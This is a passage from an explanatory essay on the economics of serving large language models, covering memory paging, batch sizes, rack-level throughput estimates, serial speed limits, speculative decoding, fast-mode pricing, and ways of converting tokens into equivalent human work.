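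Earlier systems also wasted memory. They kept each instance's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory, and because an answer's length isn't known in advance, they reserved enough space for the longest answer allowed. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, a 200-token answer left nine tenths of that space empty, and no other instance could use it.

Kwon and colleagues removed most of this waste with a program called vLLM, which they describe in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023). They borrowed the idea of *paging* from operating systems. vLLM divides the cache into small blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, because vLLM keeps a table of their locations, and an instance gets a new block only when its last one is full. With blocks of 16 tokens, no instance wastes room for more than 15 tokens. In their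 tests, vLLM had two to four times the throughput of the best earlier systems, with no loss of accuracy. Paging helps because a larger batch fits into the same memory, though *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, points out that it isn't specifically a method for batching.

Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) object in *vAttention* that paging forces programmers to rewrite the code that reads the cache so that it can find the scattered blocks, and that the new code can be slower. In one widely used library, it took up to 42% longer during prefill. Their alternative gives each instance memory that looks to the program like one unbroken stretch, while the chip's own memory system finds physical space as the text grows. However, the slowdown from paging affects only one part of each pass. In another system, they found that paging added at most 5% to the total latency, which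 is small compared with a doubling of throughput.

Prefill and decode can also share a chip. Prefill keeps the arithmetic circuits busy and uses little of the memory bandwidth, while decode does the reverse. With *chunked prefill*, the server cuts a long input into pieces and processes each piece in the same pass that generates the next token for other users. The new request uses idle arithmetic capacity, and the other users don't have to wait for the server to process a whole 8,000-token input.

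### A rack of 72 chips

Epoch AI combines most of these elements in an estimate for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips linked closely enough to work as one machine. The rack can do 720 quadrillion operations per second at 4-bit precision. Its memory holds 13.4 terabytes and delivers 576 terabytes per second. In the estimate, each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, like the report and its summary.

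At half a byte each, the trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, so reading them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Writing 1,000 tokens requires reading them 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds. Processing the input, called prefill, takes only about one millisecond per user, although the input is eight times as long as the output.

Kimi K2.6 is a *mixture of experts*. Most of its weights are divided into groups called experts, and it uses only a few experts for each token, so about 32 billion of its roughly 1,000 billion weights are active at a time. Different tokens need different experts, so the rack still reads nearly all the weights for a large batch, but it does only about a thirtieth of the arithmetic it would do if every token used every weight. This multiplies the critical batch size by the ratio of total weights to active ones. Erdil's formula gives 312 for this hardware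 before that adjustment, and 312 × 1,000 / 32 is almost 9,800.

Epoch's threshold is much lower, because it also counts the prefill and the reading of the caches. For b users, the rack needs 1.5b milliseconds of arithmetic, of which 1b is for prefill and 0.5b for decode. It needs 869 + 0.5b milliseconds of memory access, where 869 is almost entirely the time for the weights and 0.5b is for the caches. With chunked prefill, the two kinds of work overlap, so the batch takes

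max(1.5b, 869 + 0.5b) milliseconds.

The two are equal at 869 users, when the batch takes about 1.3 seconds. If the rack finished the prefill before starting the decode, the same batch would take about 2.2 seconds. Above 869 users, the total stays at 1,000 tokens per 1.5 milliseconds, or about 667,000 per second.

These figures are approximate. Epoch gives the arithmetic for decode as 0.3b in one place and 0.5b in the sum. With 0.3b, the threshold would be about 1,090 users instead of about 870. Epoch also gives the theoretical total as 610,000 tokens per second and later as 640,000, while the simplified sum gives 667,000. These discrepancies don't much affect the overall conclusion, but they mean the threshold is only known to be roughly a thousand users.

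With longer inputs, throughput stops rising at far fewer users. Epoch finds that it levels off at about 130 users with 25,000 tokens of input. In prefill, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so tripling the text more than triples the arithmetic, and fewer users are enough to keep the rack busy.

Real racks perform well below their specifications. Epoch adjusted its model to match 111 InferenceX test runs of a very similar earlier version of Kimi. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of five milliseconds per token. With these adjustments and speculative decoding, a way of getting several tokens from one pass, the estimate for one rack is about 400,000 tokens per second. A real rack also needs a much larger batch than an ideal one to be fully busy. Dividing the arithmetic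 time in the calculation above by 0.65 and the memory-access time by 0.30 makes the two equal at about 4,500 users.

Epoch assumes that users want at least 35 tokens per second, about the speed at which Moonshot serves the model. At that speed, a rack producing 400,000 tokens per second can run roughly 11,000 instances at once. The rack finishes 400 requests per second, so by Little's Law each request takes about 29 seconds, including reading the prompt.

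The memory is large enough for this. A cache for 8,000 tokens takes up about 0.28 gigabytes, so 11,400 of them need 3.2 terabytes, and the weights add half a terabyte. But the count holds only for texts of this length. Epoch's combined total for all such racks, including a newer type, falls to about a third with 25,000 tokens of input and to a fortieth with 128,000. If a single rack slows down in the same proportion, the numbers are:

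| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second | Memory for their caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 400,000 | 11,400 | 3.2 TB |
| 25,000 tokens | 120,000 | 3,400 | 3.0 TB |
| 128,000 tokens | 10,000 | 290 | 1.3 TB |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for AI agents. Epoch treats every request as new, so the rack has to read all 128,000 tokens to write 1,000. A coding agent usually adds a little to a long text that the server has already processed, so the server can reuse the cache. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6*, a guide to running the model, assumes that 70% of the input is reusable in chat. In coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded for a newer test, the median input was 140,000 tokens, and the typical session could in principle reuse 99.2% of its input (*InferenceX Articles*, 2026).

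Even with perfect reuse, the caches would limit the number of agents. Each agent would have a cache of about 4.5 gigabytes, which the rack would have to read 35 times per second. At 30% of the stated bandwidth, the rack could run about 1,000 agents, more than three times the number in the table but still far below 11,000.

Direct measurements are lower than Epoch's estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* reports that the same kind of rack handles 13,143 tokens per second per chip, counting both input and output, when each user gets 50 tokens per second. With 8,000 tokens in for every 1,000 out, a ninth of the total is output, so 72 chips would write about 105,000 tokens per second, a quarter of Epoch's figure. That is enough for 2,100 instances at 50 tokens per second, or 3,000 at 35 if the total stays the same.

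SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, with results up to 7 August 2026, lists only 4,594 tokens per second per chip under the same nominal conditions, which would support about 700 instances at 50 tokens per second. The difference might arise because SemiAnalysis repeats its tests as the software changes. Epoch acknowledges that the fastest test systems in its data were much smaller than a full rack, so its figure of 400,000 is an extrapolation. The 11,000 should therefore be read as what a well-tuned rack might reach. The measurements so far support a figure between several hundred and about 3,000.

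The number of instances also falls quickly as the speed per user rises. At 99 tokens per second per user, the rack in SemiAnalysis's comparison handles 1,548 tokens per second per chip. Doubling the speed of each instance cuts total output by almost nine tenths and leaves room for only about 125 instances on 72 chips.

### DeepSeek's service

Real customers' requests are not uniform like those used in benchmarks. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published for its actual service over the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025. DeepSeek ran two models, V3 and R1, on an average of about 227 servers with eight H800 chips each. The models took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user.

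DeepSeek's output works out to 1.94 million tokens per second. Each answer was written at 21 tokens per second, so DeepSeek was writing about 93,000 answers at any moment, on average, or about 410 per server. This doesn't include requests it was still reading or conversations in which the user was deciding what to type next.

DeepSeek used some servers to read prompts (prefill) and others to write answers (decode). It reported that a server could read 73,700 tokens per second or write 14,800. At those rates, the day's traffic would have needed about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing. The total, 226 or 227, agrees with the reported average. Each writing server was therefore producing about 700 answers at once, or 88 per chip, and each new token followed an average of 4,989 earlier ones.

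The H20 offers a rough check on the claim that decode depends more on memory than on arithmetic. LMSYS reports that Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, ran DeepSeek-R1 on servers with H20 chips, and each server generated 5,700 tokens per second. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H800's arithmetic speed, but these servers generated more than a third as many tokens per second as DeepSeek's H800 servers. The comparison is loose because the two companies used different software and somewhat different lengths of text, but it shows that a chip's arithmetic speed alone doesn't predict its output.

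DeepSeek also chose to spread its models over far more servers than a single copy needed. In V3, each token uses eight of 256 experts in a typical layer. A batch of 320 tokens therefore gives each expert only about ten, if they are evenly distributed, and the chip still has to read all of that expert's weights. Putting a different set of experts on each chip lets the servers pool their users' tokens and send each token to the chips that hold the right experts, so every expert has a larger batch. Each chip also stores fewer weights, which leaves more room for caches.

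Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concludes that each server does more work as the number of servers in such a group grows. Grouping servers also creates a lot of traffic between chips, which explains why a rack with fast internal connections performs so well. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, chips in a 72-chip rack reached 12,587 tokens per second each, while similar chips in an eight-chip server reached 4,021.

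### Many racks

When one rack can't serve all of a company's users, the company loads copies of the model onto more racks and uses a program called a *router* to send each request to one of the copies. Requests from different users don't depend on each other, so the racks don't need to exchange anything, and two racks can serve about twice as many users as one.

The simplest router sends each new request to the next machine in turn. This spreads the requests evenly but not the work, since one user may send a sentence and another a whole book. It also doesn't consider which machine has the user's conversation cached. If a user's second message goes to a different machine, that machine has to process the entire conversation again or fetch the cache from elsewhere.

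A better router considers how busy each machine is and which one already has the user's text cached. Sometimes it has to choose between a short queue and the right cache. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* compared the two approaches on 24 chips, using recorded coding sessions of about 200,000 tokens. The complete system, which routed requests by cache, separated prefill from decode, moved unused caches to other memory and used speculative decoding, had about three times the throughput of assigning requests to machines in turn. NVIDIA sells the chips and wrote the routing software, so an independent test would be stronger evidence, but a large gain is plausible when the system has already processed almost all of the input.

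Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) describes DeepSeek's system as having one load balancer for prefill, another for decode, and a cache that both can use. DeepSeek kept this cache on disk, and it already held 56.3% of the input tokens on the day reported. Disk space is much cheaper than the memory on a chip, so a company can keep far more conversations open than it can run at once. An agent that is waiting for a program to finish can leave its cache on disk without taking up a place in a batch.

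Separate pools also let an operator offer different speeds. SemiAnalysis describes a setup where one group of machines does the prefill for all requests, then passes urgent ones to machines that write for one user at a time and the rest to machines with large batches. But the router that coordinates the machines can become the bottleneck, as it did in one set of SemiAnalysis's tests.

Demand also varies over the day. DeepSeek's service needed 278 servers at its peak, compared with an average of 227, and Atlas Cloud notes that the company ran it on fewer servers at night.

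## How fast a single instance can run

Adding racks lets a company serve more users, but nobody's answer arrives any sooner, because each token depends on the one before it.

The work on each token also has a fixed order. A language model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one below. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. *Inference economics of language models* counts four matrix multiplications (the large blocks of arithmetic that apply the weights) per layer, which have to happen one after another. That makes 320 sequential steps for one token and 320,000 for a 1,000-token answer.

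Splitting each step across several chips can shorten it. Each chip stores part of the weights and does the multiplications that use them. The chips then have to exchange and add up their partial results before the next step can begin.

### Sharing one token among many chips

Erdil extends his simple formula to include the time for these exchanges. If the batch is no larger than the critical batch size, each token takes

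t = 2·k·h·(√G − 1) + p·N / (G·B).

Here G is the number of chips, k is the number of exchanges per token, and h is the time a message takes to go from one chip to the next (a *hop*). As before, p·N is the size of the weights in bytes and B is one chip's memory bandwidth.

The memory time, p·N / (G·B), falls as chips are added because each one has less to read, but the communication time rises. With 16 chips in a four-by-four grid, each exchange involves only the four chips in one row or column. The partial results take three hops to be added up, and the total takes three more to reach all four chips, which makes 2 × (√16 − 1) = 6 hops per exchange.

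For Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, and one H100 would need 41.8 milliseconds to read them. With 320 exchanges and one microsecond per hop, k·h is 0.32 milliseconds. The formula then gives:

| Chips | Memory time | Communication time | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.4 ms | 0.6 ms | 90 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 156 |
| 16 | 2.6 ms | 1.9 ms | 221 |
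| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 236 |
| 64 | 0.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 195 |
| 256 | 0.2 ms | 9.6 ms | 102 |

Beyond about 26 chips, each extra chip adds more communication time than it saves in memory time, and with 256 chips the model is slower than with eight. To find the best number exactly, one differentiates t with respect to G and sets the result to zero, which gives

G* = (p·N / (k·h·B))^(2/3) = (41.8 / 0.32)^(2/3) ≈ 25.7.

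At that point a token takes 4.2 milliseconds. Erdil gets 26 chips and 234 tokens per second, so the arithmetic holds up to rounding.

The formula overestimates speed, mainly because it leaves out the time needed to start each operation. Erdil's fuller model adds about 4 microseconds to launch each multiplication and 6.8 for each exchange. Over 320 steps these delays come to about 3.5 milliseconds, which would keep speed below 290 tokens per second even if reading the weights took no time. The fuller model also assumes that chips reach only 75% of their stated memory bandwidth, and that messages take longer between servers than within one.

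With these delays included and the weights stored in one byte each, the maximum is 152 tokens per second on 24 chips. The simple formula would give about 310 tokens per second for one-byte weights, so the delays cut the speed roughly in half. The drop from 234 to 152 understates their effect because one-byte weights take half as long to read.

Better hardware helps less than one might expect. Doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20%, because it doesn't speed up communication. In the fuller model, the same language model's maximum speed rises from 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, the next two generations.

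Larger models are slower too. Erdil finds that for models that use all their weights for every token, serial speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. Google's measurements on its PaLM models fit this well. Its best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Based on the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts about 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

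The maximum speed also depends on the model's design, so a developer has to plan for speed before training. Google built PaLM so that two parts of each layer could run side by side, which can reduce the exchanges per layer from four to two. In the simple formula, the same change would raise the maximum for a model the size of Llama 3 70B from 236 tokens per second to about 360.

### What speed costs

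If messages between chips took no time, an operator could cut the time per token to a quarter by using eight times as many chips, which would only double the cost per token, and could repeat this indefinitely. Once the delays in the simple formula are included, the fastest arrangement costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest.

In practice the cost rises much more steeply. Every user in the batch adds data to each exchange, so an operator who wants high speed has to shrink the batch, which leaves fewer users to share the cost of reading the weights. In Erdil's fuller model, at $2 per chip per hour, a good compromise for Llama 3 70B is seven chips serving 109 users at 99 tokens per second each, which costs $0.37 per million tokens.

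The maximum of 152 tokens per second needs 24 chips, which cost $48 an hour. If one user has all 24, a million tokens cost about $88. That is 54% faster than at the cheaper rate, but each token costs well over 200 times as much. Ten users could probably share the chips with little loss of speed, but each would still pay more than 20 times that rate.

Erdil also compared his model with the speeds that companies offered in 2024. The model fit best when he assumed that customers value a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed, which means they would pay up to eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. This is an inference from a few providers' prices, but it would explain why companies don't run their chips in the cheapest way.

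### Several tokens from one pass

*Speculative decoding* can produce several tokens from each pass through the large model, instead of one. A small, fast draft model generates the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in one pass, just as it processes a prompt.

For each proposed token, the server compares the probabilities that the two models assign to it. If the large model's probability is at least as high as the draft model's, the server keeps the token. If it is half as high, the server keeps the token half the time. At the first rejection, the server discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model assigns a higher probability than the draft model does. The resulting text provably has the same statistical distribution as text from the large model alone, so there is no loss of quality.

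If each token has the same chance a of being accepted and the draft has g tokens, a round produces on average

V = (1 − a^g) / (1 − a)

tokens. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. At 80%, a draft of five yields 3.36 tokens. The simple formula gives at best 4.3 milliseconds per pass for the 70-billion-weight model and about 1 for its eight-billion-weight relative. One round takes 4.3 + 5 × 1 = 9.3 milliseconds, or 2.8 per token, and the speed rises from 234 tokens per second to about 360. Much longer drafts don't help. At 80% acceptance a round can never average more than five tokens, however many the draft model proposes.

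Speculative decoding increases speed less when fixed delays dominate, because the draft model has delays of its own. In Erdil's fuller model, it raises the maximum speed from 152 to 189 tokens per second. At a fixed cost per token, it makes Llama 3 70B about 66% faster and the 405-billion-weight version twice as fast.

Epoch AI estimates that the best current methods triple a model's writing speed at the same batch size. Many newer models have a built-in component that proposes the extra tokens, so they don't need a separate draft model.

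Results in ordinary use are less impressive. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several versions of the technique in vLLM, the serving program that introduced paging, because earlier evaluations had relied on research prototypes and unrealistically small batches. The measured gains fell well short of the theoretical maximum. The large model spent most of the running time checking tokens, and the number accepted varied greatly between requests and between positions in the same answer. Large batches are a particular problem because checking several tokens per user takes arithmetic capacity that is idle only when the batch is small.

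Customers usually pay nothing extra for speculative decoding. Epoch AI thinks most major providers already use it, so the speeds they offer probably include the speedup. Multiplying those speeds by two or three to account for it would count the speedup twice.

### Memory on the chip

Groq, an American chip company, keeps the weights in memory on the processor itself instead of in separate memory chips. This memory has a bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes per second, about 24 times that of an H100, but each chip holds only about 230 megabytes. Llama 3 70B at one byte per weight therefore needs more than 300 chips. Groq arranges them in a pipeline, in which each group of chips handles a few layers and passes the result to the next group.

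In 2024, Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia-based one, according to *Inference economics of language models*. The formula predicts this because faster memory removes only one of the two delays.

Cerebras, another American company, makes a single processor from a whole wafer of silicon, while other manufacturers cut the wafer into many chips. More of the communication can then stay on one piece of silicon. Cerebras claims speeds of thousands of tokens per second for each user.

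The best-known example is GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, a coding model that OpenAI released on 12 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports that it generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. InfoQ's *OpenAI Codex-Spark Achieves Ultra-Fast Coding Speeds on Cerebras Hardware* (2026) puts the speed-up at about 15 times. Spark is also a smaller version of GPT‑5.3‑Codex, so the speed-up is not due to the hardware alone. OpenAI offered Spark first to subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month.

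A better test would run a leading model on such hardware without shrinking it. Cerebras said in February that it expected to do this in 2026. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast Preview*, describes an August preview of an OpenAI model running at 14 times its usual speed. The source is a personal blog post, so the figure needs independent measurement before anyone relies on it.

### Paying for a faster service

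Companies also sell faster versions of their leading models. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, with no change in its abilities, but the wait before the first token stays about the same. In this mode, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The Chinese version of Anthropic's page, *快速模式*, also lists the larger Claude Fable 5.2, at $16 and $80.

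Anthropic hasn't explained how it achieves this. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a reseller's page, describes it as allocating more computing power to each request. Spreading smaller batches over more chips would do that and also explain the premium.

The premium has fallen quickly. When Anthropic introduced the mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged $150 per million output tokens instead of the usual $25 (Willison, 2026, *7th February 2026*). That was six times the price for the same claimed 2.5-fold speedup. By November, the fast version of the much newer Opus 5.5 cost about a quarter as much.

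OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* likewise advertises up to 2.5 times the speed for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fast mode offers 1.5 times the speed and uses a customer's credits 2.5 times as fast, according to WorkOS, a software company that tested it. These multiples come from the sellers or are upper limits, so the gain on a given day may be smaller.

### Writing all the tokens at once

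A *diffusion language model* starts with a block of blank or random tokens and revises the whole block in parallel over repeated passes, instead of generating text from left to right. If a 1,000-token answer needs 50 passes instead of 1,000, the fixed delays occur only 50 times. Each pass requires far more arithmetic, but a server with few users has plenty of spare computing capacity.

Mercury 2, a diffusion model from the company Inception, wrote 1,075 tokens per second in June 2026, according to MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which reproduces measurements by the independent tracker Artificial Analysis. The next fastest model on that list reached 358.

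It is unclear whether such models can match the best conventional ones. In the autumn, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed Mercury 2.5 and Google's DiffusionGemma but gave no intelligence score for either. Revising in parallel can also introduce errors, because a model that fills two interdependent blanks in the same pass may choose words that don't fit together. It then needs more passes to repair them.

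### How fast the leading models are

In spot checks in May 2026, Epoch AI found speeds of 30 to 35 tokens per second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch cautions that such figures vary a lot over time.

By the end of October, most of the leading models were faster. Artificial Analysis measures output speed from the moment the first piece of the response arrives, so the figure excludes any earlier wait. The words in brackets are settings for how long the model should reason before answering, and the last column is the total time for an answer of about 500 tokens, including that reasoning:

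| Model | Intelligence score | Tokens per second | Seconds to a complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 83 | 110 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | 97 | 649 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | 79 | 244 |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 51 | 58 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 49 | 65 | 226 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 32 | 81 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | 234 | 329 |
| K2 Horizon 375B A23B | 18 | 681 | 6 |
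| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 12 | 439 | 8 |

A leading model typically writes 55 to 100 tokens per second, or roughly 40 to 75 words. The fastest entry, Celeris-1, reached 1,663 tokens per second but has no intelligence score. The scored models that exceed 400 tokens per second are far weaker than the leaders.

The same model can run at different speeds at different times. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* earlier listed GPT-6 Astra (max) at 54 tokens per second, compared with 79 in October. The provider may have changed its software, hardware or batch sizes, and demand also varies.

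Output speed is a poor guide to how soon an answer arrives. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting has the highest output speed of the top three models but by far the longest total time. Its first visible token appeared after 644 seconds. If it was reasoning at 97 tokens per second throughout, it generated about 62,000 hidden tokens before a 500-token answer. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort has a lower output speed but finishes in 12 seconds because it reasons much less. It scores six points lower than it does at maximum effort.

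Long prompts increase the wait before a model starts responding. Epoch AI measured the time to the first token for prompts of different lengths. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, this time grew more than proportionally with prompt length, as one would expect from the arithmetic of prefill.

### Waiting for the rest of the world

An agent writes a command, waits for the program to run or the web page to load, then reads the result and writes the next command. Faster token generation shortens only the time the agent spends writing.

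WorkOS ran the same coding work through Codex and through OpenAI's API. On one route, the runs took 2,230 seconds and the agents averaged 28 output tokens per second over each full run, while on the other they took 1,544 seconds and averaged 39. There were only four runs on each route, and the difference may reflect how OpenAI manages its servers. But the averages suggest that an agent's effective speed can be well below the output rates listed in tables.

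By those figures, each run produced about 60,000 tokens. At 80 tokens per second, an agent would take 12.5 minutes to write that many. If it also runs a one-minute set of tests ten times, the job takes 22.5 minutes. A fast mode at 2.5 times the speed cuts the writing to five minutes and the job to 15. At 1,000 tokens per second, the writing takes one minute and the job 11. The model is then more than 12 times as fast, but the job finishes only about twice as fast, and more token speed can't bring it below the ten minutes the tests take.

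Small delays also add up. Artificial Analysis recorded a wait of about one second before the first token from GPT-6.1 Terra, even with reasoning switched off. An agent that makes 200 tool calls would spend more than three minutes waiting, although reusing the cache should shorten some of the waits. A fast mode that speeds up only the output wouldn't shorten them.

OpenAI worked on the same problem when it released Codex-Spark. At 1,000 tokens per second, a model writes a 200-token command in a fifth of a second, so setting up a new connection for each request could take longer than writing the command. TechInformed reports that OpenAI introduced a connection that stays open between requests.

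Published times per task can miss such waits. *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* from Artificial Analysis gives 19.2 minutes per task, and the highest-scoring model in the site's *LLM Leaderboard* took 41.5 minutes in late November. Artificial Analysis calculates these times by dividing output tokens by the model's overall output speed, according to its Japanese page *モデル比較*. A test suite that runs for an hour produces no output tokens from the model, so it would add nothing to these times.

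Vendors and users largely agree on when speed is worth paying for. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that Anthropic recommends the standard mode for long autonomous runs, and Vaughan also rates extra speed as low in value there, because no developer is waiting. This is sensible advice about money, but it doesn't apply when a deadline depends on the result. In that case, a team may gain more from faster tests than from a faster model.

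## Converting tokens into human work

A person's work can be measured in hours, but an AI system's work is usually recorded in tokens, and it isn't obvious how many tokens equal an hour of human work. The conversion can be based on the information in the text, the computing power behind it, the words a person thinks, or the tokens a model uses on a job that takes a person a known amount of time. For the same company on the same day, these methods give estimates ranging from the equivalent of about 100,000 workers to more than 250 million.

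### Bits in the text

Zheng and Meister's method gives an expert typist 10 bits per second. The same method works for an instance that writes 35 tokens per second, about the speed of GPT-5.5 in May 2026. A token of English is about four characters long and each character carries about one bit, so

35 tokens per second × 4 characters per token × 1 bit per character = 140 bits per second.

By this measure the instance matches 14 expert typists, or about 33 average ones. This comparison is fair if the job is to type text that somebody has already chosen.

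Bits measure only how predictable a text is, so they are a poor measure of the thought behind it, whether a typist or a model produced it. Fluent text is also the easiest output for a language model to produce, because its training consists largely of predicting text. Measured in bits, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores four and a half times as high as Claude Opus 5.5, although Artificial Analysis gave Flash-Lite a far lower intelligence score.

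The result also depends on whether hidden reasoning counts. The 500-token answer that took Opus 5.5 nearly eleven minutes contains 2,000 bits, a rate of 3 bits per second, which is slower than an average typist. Including the hidden reasoning raises the rate to nearly 390 bits per second. Only the lower figure is consistent with Zheng and Meister's method, which also leaves out the moves that a chess player considers and rejects.

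### Operations in the brain

Another approach compares hardware instead of text. It divides a computer's operations per second by the number a computer would need to do what a human brain does.

The usual source for that number is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered several methods:

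- Estimate the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- Take a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole.
- Use the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit of information to set an upper limit.

He also briefly discusses a method based on how much information the brain's parts send to one another. He gives most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms, which suggests that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

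A rack of 72 Nvidia chips that does 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second amounts to 720 brains at Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, 72,000 brains at 10¹³, and about seven at 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith's figure is also an estimate of how much computation would be *enough* with the right software, which may be very hard to create. He explicitly doesn't offer it as the brain's equivalent. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so this conversion counts it as one person whether it runs a language model or a weather forecast. When it runs a model with eight billion weights, it can generate about 62,000 tokens per second for about 300 users. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, but a chip generating text for users often has too little.

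### Words in the head

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt assumes that humans think at 380 words per minute and compares this with a model's writing speed. The figure comes from Korba (1990), who studied the inner speech of people solving problems.

Inner speech is heavily abbreviated. Someone looking for their keys might think "kitchen?" where they would say aloud "perhaps I left them in the kitchen". The rate of 380 words per minute is for this abbreviated speech. When Korba expanded it into full sentences, the rate exceeded 4,000, and Steinhardt puts it at about 4,200. Steinhardt used 380 because it is close to the speeds at which people read and listen, which he gives as about 300 and 400 words per minute.

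At four tokens to three words, a person who thinks at 380 words per minute gets through about 500 tokens per minute, or 240,000 in an eight-hour day. GPT-4 wrote at about the same rate in April 2023, producing 493 tokens per minute. An instance that writes 35 tokens per second produces 2,100 per minute, about four times the human rate.

The expanded rate reverses this conclusion. At 4,200 words, or 5,600 tokens, per minute, a person is more than twice as fast as the instance. It is hard to say which rate is fairer. Models often reason in something close to full sentences, and Steinhardt remarks that a model needs more words than a person to do the same work. He also notes that a model's words may be finished code or an argument with references, and people think much faster than they can produce either.

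People don't talk to themselves all day, either. In some studies, participants carry a beeper and note what was in their mind just before it sounded. They report inner speech in only 20% to 23% of these moments, according to *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, a personal web page that reviews the studies. The page combines the 23% with a rate of 260 words per minute to get 76,000 tokens of inner speech in 16 waking hours. Eight hours would contain 38,000, less than a sixth of the usual figure. The rest of the time, people are picturing things, feeling things or thinking without words. An architect picturing a staircase from different angles may be working hard without producing any tokens.

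*Counting AGIs*, an essay about how many human-level AI systems could run at once, lists four human speeds, from 1.16 tokens per second for typing to 13.33, a deliberately generous figure for writing, thinking and speaking combined. Over eight hours, a person would produce between 33,000 and 384,000 tokens at these speeds, so the choice of speed alone can change the estimated number of workers more than tenfold.

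### Tokens per finished task

Conversion by tasks means counting the tokens a model uses to complete a task that takes a person an hour. This method doesn't require defining a thought.

The best-known figures for how long tasks take people come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and people and agents generally get the same instructions and tools.

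On tasks of this kind, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, according to Epoch AI. Eight hours of work would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, about 3 to 33 times the 240,000 that a person supposedly thinks in a day. *Counting AGIs* makes a similar adjustment, which it calls "capabilities per token", and considers models that need between 1 and 10,000 times as many tokens as a person.

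The ratio varies with the kind of work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person would need. A model that doesn't reason first can translate a 1,500-word letter in roughly 2,000 tokens, while a translator who spends an hour on it thinks the equivalent of about 30,000 tokens.

The ratio may also change with the length of the job, and multiplying by eight assumes that it doesn't. In a note on how to measure agents, METR (2026) treats quality as a function of spending. Write s_A(x) for the score an agent reaches with x tokens, and s_H(h) for the score a person reaches in h hours. A fixed rate of r tokens per hour is correct only if

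s_A(r·h) = s_H(h) for every h.

METR thinks this condition fails for most tasks today. Agents do better than people when both have a small budget but worse when both have a large one. An agent may well need eight times as many tokens to fix eight separate one-hour bugs as to fix one, but a single problem that takes a person eight hours could require far more than that, or the agent might never solve it.

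METR compared AI agents with people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It looked for the largest budget at which an agent improves the training at least as much as a person with the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that this budget was in the low thousands of dollars for individual models, while people had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the task. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so later ones may do better.

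### Epoch's count of digital workers

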